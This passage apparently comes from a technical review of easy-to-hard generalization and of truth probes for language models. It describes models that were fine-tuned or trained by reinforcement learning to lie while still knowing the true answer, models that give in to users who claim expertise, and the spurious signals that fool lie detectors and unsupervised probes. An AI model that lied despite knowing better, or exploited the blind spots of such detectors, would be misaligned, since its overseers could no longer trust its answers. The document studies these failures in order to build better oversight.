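The chess test also has a weakness, which Burns and colleagues point out. A puzzle's rating describes how hard the whole sequence of moves is for people, but the model had to find only the first move, and some highly rated puzzles may start with an obvious one. Errors in the difficulty measure usually make transfer look better than it is, because some hard examples end up in the easy set. The researchers suspected this had happened in another experiment, where GPT-4 rated the difficulty of questions and training on the easiest 30% or 50% gave very good results.

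Kordi et al. split six datasets much more finely. They rated each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered it, divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and weakened as the groups got further apart. When they were far apart, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

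This seems to contradict the 70% to 100% reported two years earlier. Kordi et al. suggest that the difficulty ratings explain the discrepancy, since in most of their datasets what people consider hard barely matched what models found hard. If a college question is only slightly harder than a school question for a language model, good transfer between the two is unsurprising. That cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer with a difficulty measure based on models. The two studies also measured different things. SGR compares easy training with hard training, while Kordi et al. tested whether training on one group helps across the whole range of difficulty. In their smallest dataset, each group had only about 75 questions, so some of the variation between groups is probably noise.

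### Harder in three different ways

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built problems that get harder in controlled ways. They are a separate team from the one that trained the mathematics judge. Their 40 problem templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic, and each has a complexity setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalization.

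In exploratory generalization, the test problem needs the same method on a larger case. For example, a model that has learned to count the rectangles inside an octagon must count those inside a twelve-sided figure. In compositional generalization, the model learns two skills separately and must combine them on the test. For example, it learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, and must then find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In transformative generalization, the familiar method stops working. Listing cases works for counting the five-letter words that can be made from a few letters, but counting words of any length $n$ needs a different method, such as overcounting and subtracting the extras.

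Exploratory generalization worked best. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on a family of deduction puzzles by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles, from a starting point of 30%. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points, respectively. The gains also shrank as the test problems moved further beyond the training levels. On greatest common divisors, the same training raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% and left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

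Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training did not improve performance on level 5 either. If a hard-trained copy, trained on level 5 itself, also stayed at 3%, the failure would not be evidence about easy-to-hard transfer, because the model could not learn the task from this training. Sun, Hu and colleagues did not train on level 5, so the model may have failed to transfer what it learned, or it may have been unable to learn level 5 from this training.

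Compositional gains were small, mostly around 6 points or none, even when the model had become good at both skills. In the transformative tests, accuracy on the problems that needed a new idea stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, training on ordinary matrix problems lowered accuracy on unusual problems about the rank of a matrix from 70% to 40%. The model had become better at the familiar method and used it where it didn't apply.

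These three results apply to different kinds of hard case. The exploratory results are somewhat encouraging for hard cases that are longer versions of the easy ones. When hard cases look like easy ones but need a different method, training on easy examples is likely to have no effect or to hurt performance.

### Experiments from the past year

The newer experiments mostly use small open models, but they control the data better. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated word problems and logic puzzles so that no test question could have appeared in pretraining. In one family of problems, difficulty is the number of reasoning steps. They trained models with reinforcement learning on problems of 1 to 5 steps and tested them on problems of up to 18. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama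 3.2.

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, untrained | 95 | 39 | 16 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 billion, trained on 1–5 steps | 98 | 90 | 87 | 71 | 60 | 27 |
| 3 billion, untrained | 100 | 75 | 70 | 59 | 62 | 44 |
| 3 billion, trained on 1–5 steps | 100 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 87 |

Training on easy problems greatly improved both models on longer ones. The larger model got 87% of the longest problems right, twice its untrained score. The smaller model gained 55 points on ten-step problems, but its accuracy still fell with every few extra steps, and it got most problems longer than ten steps wrong.

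The training method mattered a great deal. When Mordig and colleagues fine-tuned models on written-out solutions instead, accuracy on harder problems sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model the structure of particular problems, while reinforcement learning rewards it for searching. The order of the examples made no consistent difference, so presenting easy problems first did not help the models extend the method to harder ones.

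*Wan-R1* (2026) found a similar contrast in a model that solves mazes by generating video and was trained only on easy mazes. The fine-tuned version scored 40.1% on easy mazes and 6.0% on hard ones. The version trained with reinforcement learning did far better on hard mazes, but its score still fell from 97.0% to 57.2%.

Fine-tuning on easy examples carries over to hard ones better when the labels include the reasoning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models learned a box-pushing puzzle and a card game from easy examples. Models trained on worked steps handled larger boards and bigger hands better than models trained only on final answers. A model trained only on answers can learn any method that produces them, including one that works only on small cases.

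*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports results closer to the early optimistic ones. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. Students trained only on grade-school word problems scored, on average, within two points of students trained only on extremely hard mathematics. Both groups improved substantially, but they generally trailed students trained on a mixture of difficulties. The difficulty of the training questions mattered little here, but the score is an average over several tests, and the teacher gave guidance on questions of every difficulty.

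The training set and the target cases can also differ in ways other than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* used planning problems written as ordinary sentences, graphs or computer code, with the same underlying solution in each form. Models that learned to solve the graph or code version often failed to solve the same problem in sentences. A test that changes only the difficulty will miss such failures, so the hard test cases should also look like the cases the model will be used on.

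Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models start from higher accuracy, and in the table above, higher starting accuracy went with better transfer. How far this pattern continues is an open question, so a developer should run the three-copy test on the model they intend to use.

### Answers the model may have seen before

A model's pretraining data may include test questions from a public dataset, along with their answers. Hase and colleagues say they could not rule this out for any of their four datasets. One of the models they tested, Qwen-72B, seemed to have trained on StrategyQA with worked solutions.

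This contamination can make transfer look much better than it is. Suppose that training on any examples, easy or hard, leads the model to repeat memorised answers worth 10 points on the test. Easy training also adds 1 point of real skill, and hard training adds 5. The measured SGR is then 11/15, or 73%. On fresh questions the memorised answers are useless, and the SGR is 1/5, or 20%. If the untrained copy already repeats the memorised answers, all three scores are high and the gap between them may be too small to measure.

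Testers can avoid this by using private questions, questions written after the model's pretraining data was collected, or generated questions. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate new problems at any chosen difficulty and check the answers automatically. The accuracy of leading models from early 2025 fell sharply between the easy and hard settings. For OpenAI's o3-mini, it fell 72% on code tasks and 34% on graph problems. The models had no memorised answers to use, though they may well have seen these types of puzzle before.

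Fresh questions do not remove a broader form of contamination, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Pretraining data contains a huge amount of human reasoning at every level people have mastered, including college physics and expert chess. Labels on easy questions may work so well because the model has already read many correct answers to harder questions of the same kind. No such answers exist for tasks beyond what any person can do. Their photograph experiment avoids this problem because the stronger model was pretrained on images without labels, and it still recovered 42% of the gap. That is encouraging, but classifying photographs is easy for people.

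### Why the curve stops where the labels stop

These experiments can test transfer because somebody could supply an answer to every hard question in them. They therefore cover only the levels of difficulty for which labels exist.

Extrapolating from accuracy on easy problems can overestimate accuracy on harder ones, even when the task stays the same and only the number of steps grows. In the table above, the 1-billion-parameter model scored between 90% and 99% after training on problems of one to five steps. A straight line fitted to those five scores predicts 83% at ten steps. Assuming instead that each step has the same chance of success, the five-step score gives a prediction of 81%. The model actually got 60%. On problems of 11 to 18 steps, the straight line predicts about 74%, but the model averaged 27%.

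The same straight-line method predicts about 95% at ten steps for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 94%. A tester with only the scores for one to five steps could not have known that the forecast would hold for one model and fail for the other. The smaller model's slight dip at five steps is a hint, but many curves fit five points, and they diverge quickly outside that range.

A model can also change how it works as problems get harder. Sun, Hu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, on matrix problems it got wrong. Calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the lowest difficulty level but under 40% at level 7, where guesses about the answer took up much of the space. The calculations it did were more accurate at the higher levels. A curve fitted to the easy levels, where the model mostly calculates, may therefore not describe its performance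 at harder levels, where it guesses more.

A tester can check a forecast before relying on it by also hiding the hardest labelled level, predicting the score there from the easier levels, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is wrong, there is no reason to trust the forecast one level further on. If it is right, it gives some support for forecasting another step of similar size, provided that the next step is hard in the same way. This condition holds when moving from ten reasoning steps to twelve, but not when moving from questions that experts can answer to questions that nobody can check, because the people supplying the labels may start to make mistakes that the model has learned to copy, and none of the easier levels includes such a case.

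The best available substitute is a set of hard questions that the people who label the easy examples would get wrong, with answers from a more reliable source, such as a specialist or a program. Suppose junior doctors label the easy medical cases, and specialists supply the answers to cases that junior doctors often misjudge. If a model trained on the easy labels also does well on those harder cases, it is more accurate on them than the doctors who labeled its training data. The test cannot detect the specialists' own mistakes.

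## Looking for signals that match the truth only on easy cases

A model can do well on hard questions with known answers and still be relying on the wrong signal. Suppose the correct solutions in a mathematics set tend to be longer, because students who got stuck wrote less. A model that learns to prefer long solutions will score well on that set and on any harder set written by similar students. But it will also approve a long, wrong proof from another AI system whose proofs are no more likely to be correct when they are long.

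In this example, length is a salient non-truth feature, meaning it stands out more in the model's activations than truth does, so training may pick up length instead.

### How a truth probe learns from easy statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements that are clearly true or false. One of their datasets has 1,980 comparisons of two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false.

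They gave a Llama 2 model one statement at a time and recorded its activations at the closing full stop, in one chosen layer. Each statement thus became a list of thousands of numbers. They averaged the lists for the true statements, averaged the lists for the false ones, and subtracted:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

To judge a new statement, they multiplied its list by $\theta$ entry by entry and added up the products, counting a high total as "true". Probes trained on number comparisons with this method and others labelled statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models, although the topics are unrelated.

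That result required training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds, so the activations for a true "larger than" statement resemble those for a false "smaller than" one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separate in the same direction for both kinds.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association between words. The words in "The city of Paris is in France" are closely associated, and they remain so when adding "not" makes the statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's probability as text and its truth was 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe trained to recognise probable text, with no true or false labels,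 did well on the Spanish translations and worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with "not" by describing the activations for a statement as a sum of parts:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not". A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the gap it gives between true and false is proportional to

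$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Adding more affirmative statements would not reveal this, because $p$ is the same in all of them. By training on both affirmative and negated statements, the researchers could isolate $t_G$, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A detector built this way caught lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy. In 2024 this was a strong reason to hope that training on easy statements would be enough.

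### Looking for truth without labels

If easy labels can mislead, a developer might try using no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the best-known method of this kind. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe that turns each version into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

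$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

over all the questions. The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when one of the two versions gets a probability near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

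Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method got 71.2% of questions right, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The method also stayed accurate when the prompt included wrong answers to other questions. For the one model that these prompts misled, direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the method's loss does not determine which of its two groups is the true one. The researchers chose whichever reading scored higher, which requires knowing the correct answers, though they suggest a way to do without them in principle.

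Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe makes both terms exactly zero if it sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A probe that tracks truth can do no better, so which property the trained probe tracks depends on which ones stand out in the activations.

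They showed this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were meant to learn whether each review was positive, but their accuracy on that fell to 50%, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more natural version, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned Alice's opinion.

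A subtler test left out Alice's opinion on the question at hand and used worked examples to show that she answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. A tester who averaged over topics, or trained a single probe, could easily have missed the problem.

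Easy labels rule out most such accidents, because a random property won't match them. But they can't rule out a property that never varies in the easy examples, such as one involving Alice when the examples are number comparisons that never mention her.

### Less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues tested whether easy labels are enough in practice. In each experiment, the method gets an unlabelled hard set, a labelled easy set and a base model, which has only been pretrained. The method gets no information about which misleading features the hard set contains, how many of its examples are true, or whether every question has an answer. The researchers keep correct labels for a separate test set.

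The easy-trained method is a probe trained on the "larger than" statements from Marks and Tegmark. The unsupervised methods include a probe along the direction in which the paired activations vary most, contrast-consistent search, and bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's own earlier answers as worked examples. Methods trained on correct labels show what is achievable.

#### Features that stand out more than truth

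In the first set of experiments, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a school word problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers then attached a misleading feature to one solution at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor agreed with one answer. Most lost up to 5 points when one solution had odd punctuation, and up to 2 when one was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor had a larger effect because agreement with a person stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense.

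The researchers attached the features at random, so a method that followed them would be right half the time. A feature that matched the truth in easy cases and contradicted it in hard ones would do more harm than these figures suggest.

The result was starker for political statements from a fact-checking website, which have one label for factual correctness and another, uncorrelated label for political leaning. The methods labelled political leaning when the prompt asked for it, and mostly still did so when the prompt asked for factual correctness. This includes the probe trained on number comparisons, which had seen no political statements. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether reader comments from a news site were sexually explicit, nearly every method gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness.

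#### Lopsided data

Many real uses involve looking for something rare. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They set the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training set to 50%, 99% or 100%, and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

With 99% or 100% safe examples, the probe trained on easy examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and no other method got above 0.75. The probe never uses the lopsided set, so the imbalance can't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with balanced data.

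Unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall, so a method that sorts them by length barely separates the two.

The command data also contain a misleading feature that nobody planted. Because of how the original experiment worked, a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that only recognised the weaker model's writing would score 0.79. The 0.87 is higher, but some of it could come from recognising that writing.

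On the word problems, contrast-consistent search did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every one was incorrect. We would expect the decline because the method subtracts the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions of the claims. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. The same reasoning predicts a decline when every claim is incorrect, and Canavan and colleagues don't explain why none appeared.

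#### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixes solutions to word problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measure this as the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation within the mathematics:

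$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ is the set of mathematics scores, $P$ is the set of political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the averages are equal and the variance is 4 for the mathematics scores and 0.4 for the political ones, the result is 0.91. If the two sets of scores look alike, the result is 0.5.

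Every easy-trained and unsupervised method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. A developer who planned to act only on confident answers would therefore have acted on political opinions about as readily as on arithmetic. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some unsupervised methods learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of true answers from false ones. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial mixture contributed to this failure.

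A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did well on the task. The model's activations therefore contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the methods without those labels failed to use it.

#### Two attempted remedies

One remedy trains the probe on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones together, in the hope that the hard examples bring out the prominent features and the easy labels exclude the wrong ones. The other combines up to 256 probes, in case at least one of them tracks the truth. Canavan and colleagues weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by how well it did on the easy set.

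Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither did reliably. Ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation were the only methods that followed factual correctness over political leaning when asked to, but they failed in the same way as the others on the reader comments. With the larger model, mixing in unlabelled data did worse on the lopsided commands than using the easy labels alone. An existing fix, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, made no appreciable difference when the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

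The experiments cover prompts and probes on models from 2024. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results are only a warning about those methods. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", which gave those probes some help.

### From one kind of falsehood to another

The hard cases may also involve a different kind of falsehood. In 2024, the evidence on whether probes carry over to other kinds was still mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that a probe trained on one popular set of questions about common misconceptions scored 82% on that set but averaged 54% on others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number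 of examples, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect a model's own errors across ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but a simple score based on the probability the model gave its own answer usually did as well. Probes beat this score mainly when transferring between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Some of the transfer in earlier work may therefore have come from the model's confidence, which can be measured without a probe, rather than from general knowledge of truth.

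The most thorough test is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, February 2026), which trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe carried over well to the other four. The researchers then asked a model science and mathematics questions, and asked each one again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. On cases where the model changed its answer to match the user's, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

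Their other difficult dataset puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against what the user asked for, so the dataset counts it as the lie. Probes trained on ordinary truth again scored about 0.55. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the ordinary kinds scored about 0.28, well below chance, partly because the researchers defined a lie in a way that runs against literal truth. The result still shows that if a developer's easy set rewarded doing what the user expects, the probe would mark false statements as honest more often than true ones.

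Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, and it did well on all of them. These activations therefore contain a direction that works for every kind, but training on any single kind fails to find it. Ying and colleagues also found a measure of similarity between two probes that predicts almost perfectly how well one will transfer to the other's data. However, it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, which a developer with unlabelled hard cases doesn't have.

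They compared models before and after training them as assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds scored 0.74 on the cases of giving in to a user before that training, and 0.62 after it. A test on the base model may therefore overstate how well a probe will work on the model people use.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went on to look for the signals that such probes follow in place of truth. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and tested eight existing probes on the results. Most separated the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after a prompt describing the character, and every true one after an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising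 the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33.

They then built datasets in which a suspected signal always pointed to the wrong answer. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.5, most of them below 0.2. The exception had truth and falsehood reversed on another of the tests. A probe trained on simple true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark's were, scored 0.07, so it separated the answers almost perfectly by whether they followed the instruction.

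The researchers fixed that kind of probe by adding examples with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The probe then scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same character prompt. This is encouraging because the training statements were still easy ones about cities, translations and chemical symbols. But the fix worked because the researchers knew which signals to separate from truth.

Changing only the format seems to be less of a problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain text usually ranked true simple statements above false ones in a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 for two models. The paper warns, however, that the probe may track how coherent or probable a statement is rather than whether it is true.

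A probe's accuracy on held-out easy cases does not show which signal it has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the labels fit both. Two probes trained on such conversations, with slightly different instructions to the model, both got every held-out ally case right. When tested on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Probes trained on conversations of both kinds recovered the true bit, though they also had about twice as many examples. The prompt states the bit, so these probes may only have been detecting a copy of it.

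### A checklist for testers

The tester starts by listing the features that might go with the truth in the easy data. These are the ones that have already caused trouble:

| Feature to vary | Why it can match truth on easy cases | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the text is | Simple true statements are often familiar phrases | A false statement made of familiar words, such as "Paris is not in France" |
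| Agreement with someone in the prompt | People mentioned in easy examples are usually right | A professor who endorses the wrong answer |
| Obedience to instructions | The correct answer usually follows them too | A correct answer in the wrong format beside a wrong answer in the right one |
| Length, punctuation, tense | Careful work may look different from careless work | A short correct solution beside a long wrong one |
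| Political leaning, tone or topic | One side or topic may supply most of the true examples | True and false statements from every side |
| Who or what wrote the text | Good and bad examples may come from different sources | The same author for both |

Then the tester builds a matched test set for each feature. The feature agrees with the truth in half of the cases and disagrees in the other half, and the cases are otherwise as similar as possible. The correct answers have to come from someone more reliable than the people who labelled the easy set. The tester needs to score the two halves separately. Suppose a method gets 85% right when the feature agrees and 65% when it disagrees. In a natural sample where the feature agrees nine times in ten, the method would score 83% overall, which would hide the gap.

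With 100 cases in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 11 points between two scores near 80%. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 cases in each half.

A tester can find some of a method's errors without labelled answers. The tester copies each target case, changing only an irrelevant feature, such as which answer a professor prefers, and counts how often the method's answer changes. Each change means at least one of the two answers is wrong. If 30% of the answers change, the method is wrong on at least 15% of the prompts, counting both originals and copies, however hard the questions are. A low rate of change proves little, since a method can be consistently wrong. Retraining with several random starts and prompt wordings gives the same kind of evidence.

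The tester should also include questions that have no answer, or whose answer the model could not know, and compare the model's confidence on these with its confidence on ordinary questions.

Some results should stop a developer from relying on the method:

- On the cases where a feature disagrees with the truth, the method does no better than guessing, or no better than the untrained model with a good prompt.
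- Changing an irrelevant feature changes more answers than the task can tolerate.
- The method is about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and the plan depends on acting only on confident answers.

The developer can add examples that separate the feature from truth and train again, as von Klinski and colleagues did, but then needs a fresh test on features that the new training data did not cover. In their results for Gemma 4, a 2026 model, a probe that works by asking the model whether it has just lied scored almost perfectly on all three of their datasets for misleading signals but 0.17 on the role-playing answers that shared a prompt. It must therefore have relied on some signal that none of the three datasets had separated from truth.

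The most important feature to vary is whether the checker would believe the answer, which is also the most difficult to vary. Hard cases with answers from specialists, like the medical ones that junior doctors misjudge, can separate what the checker would believe from what is true.

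## Testing hard cases on which the model answers falsely although it knows better

Suppose a medical model learned from labels written by junior doctors. On a hard case, it gives the diagnosis a junior doctor would give, and a specialist disagrees. The model may lack the knowledge to do better, or it may have worked out the specialist's answer and given the other one because its training rewarded what junior doctors believe. The wrong answer is the same either way, so a tester can't tell which happened from the error rate on an ordinary set of hard questions.

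A method that fails to draw the right answer out of a model is at fault only if the model has that answer. Researchers therefore build cases in which the model has the right answer but gives a false one. They train a model to answer questions correctly in one setting and falsely in another. Its correct answers in the first setting are evidence that it has the knowledge it fails to report in the second.

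### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make one specific kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, each prompt gives an addition problem, a proposed answer and a name, and the model replies "True" or "False". The model should compare the proposed answer with the real sum for Alice, and with the real sum after raising its first digit by one for Bob. Since 36 + 52 is 88, the model should accept 88 and reject 98 for Alice, and do the reverse for Bob. It should reject 81 for both.

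Bob's rules in the other datasets resemble shortcuts a hurried person might take. He counts a product review as positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and he accepts a book's author if the first name is right. He places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, which actually means it is in the Eastern Hemisphere. Five of the 12 datasets are arithmetic, and the others cover cities, books, science questions, reviews and whether one sentence implies another. The researchers fine-tuned eight models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters on each dataset separately, producing 96 models.

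"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" calls the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. The main test trains a probe on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions, which the model answers truthfully, and applies it to Bob's hard questions, which the model answers untruthfully, so difficulty and truthfulness change together. Alice's labels fit two rules equally well, "report what is true" and "report what the model is about to answer", but the rules give different answers on Bob's questions.

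Averaged over models and datasets, a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.53, while a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. When the researchers changed only the name and not the difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own questions recovered 98%, so the false answers had not erased the information about which statements were true.

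Two unsupervised methods, contrast-consistent search and one that follows the direction in which paired activations vary most, each recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions alone. When trained on the data they were designed for, which was all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones, they recovered only 15% and 36% respectively, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe meant "true". The extra data may have hurt these methods because it gave them Bob's rule as another pattern to find.

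On two datasets the ratio is meaningless because the floor and ceiling nearly coincide. For state and provincial capitals, Bob accepts the largest city in the region as the capital, which it often is. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the recoveries ranged from −93% to −843%. On the authors dataset, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and one method recovered +538% while another recovered −2,380%. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before computing the overall ratio, so these two datasets did not dominate the overall result.

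### Where in the model the probe looks

The 75% depends on the choice of layer. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared. In the last layers, they sometimes switched to tracking the model's answer. Probes that scored equally well on Alice's easy questions could differ widely on Bob's hard ones, so the easy-question scores did not show which probes would switch.

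The researchers therefore fixed a rule that chooses a layer using only easy data, so a developer could apply it without any hard labels. For each layer they measured how far the probe's AUROC on easy questions rose above 0.5, and they took the earliest layer that reached at least 95% of the largest rise. But the rule works only if truth becomes readable at an earlier layer than the false answer does, and that may not hold for every model.

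Jayabahu found a similar pattern in a secret-bit game in which a model tells the truth to allies and lies to rivals. The model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had learned to lie through reinforcement learning and lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The same kind of probe was perfect at some earlier layers.

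Ally-trained probes did worse in a harder version of the game, where the prompt no longer stated the bit and the model had to work it out by comparing two quantities. For this version, Jayabahu instructed the model to lie, because three attempts at reinforcement learning had failed to produce a reliable liar. The ally-trained probes scored between 0.37 and 0.55 at the layers sampled, too low to be much use. A probe also trained on labelled lies still recovered the bit perfectly in the deeper layers. These results call for some caution, since the model answered even allies correctly only 73% of the time. Still, this version is closer than the easier one to the hard cases a developer would face, because those usually require the model to work something out.

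Recovery also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single question format with a mixture of ten or more for one 7-billion-parameter model, average recovery over all methods fell from 63% to 41%. It returned to 61% when every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct.

### Raising an alarm without knowing the answer

A developer may only need to know which answers not to trust. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an answer if the model's internal activity looks different from its activity on trusted cases. It doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour.

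Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer on Alice's easy questions. Running them all on a question gives a list of numbers $x$, one for each layer, measuring how strongly that layer's probe favours "true". From Alice's easy questions, they computed the average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers move together. The alarm score for a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

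$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose the numbers at two layers each average 0 with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A question that gives 2 at both layers has a distance of about 2.1. A question that gives 2 at one layer and −2 at the other has a distance of about 8.9, although each number is ordinary on its own. Bob's questions would produce this kind of disagreement if the middle layers still represent the truth while the last ones represent the false answer.

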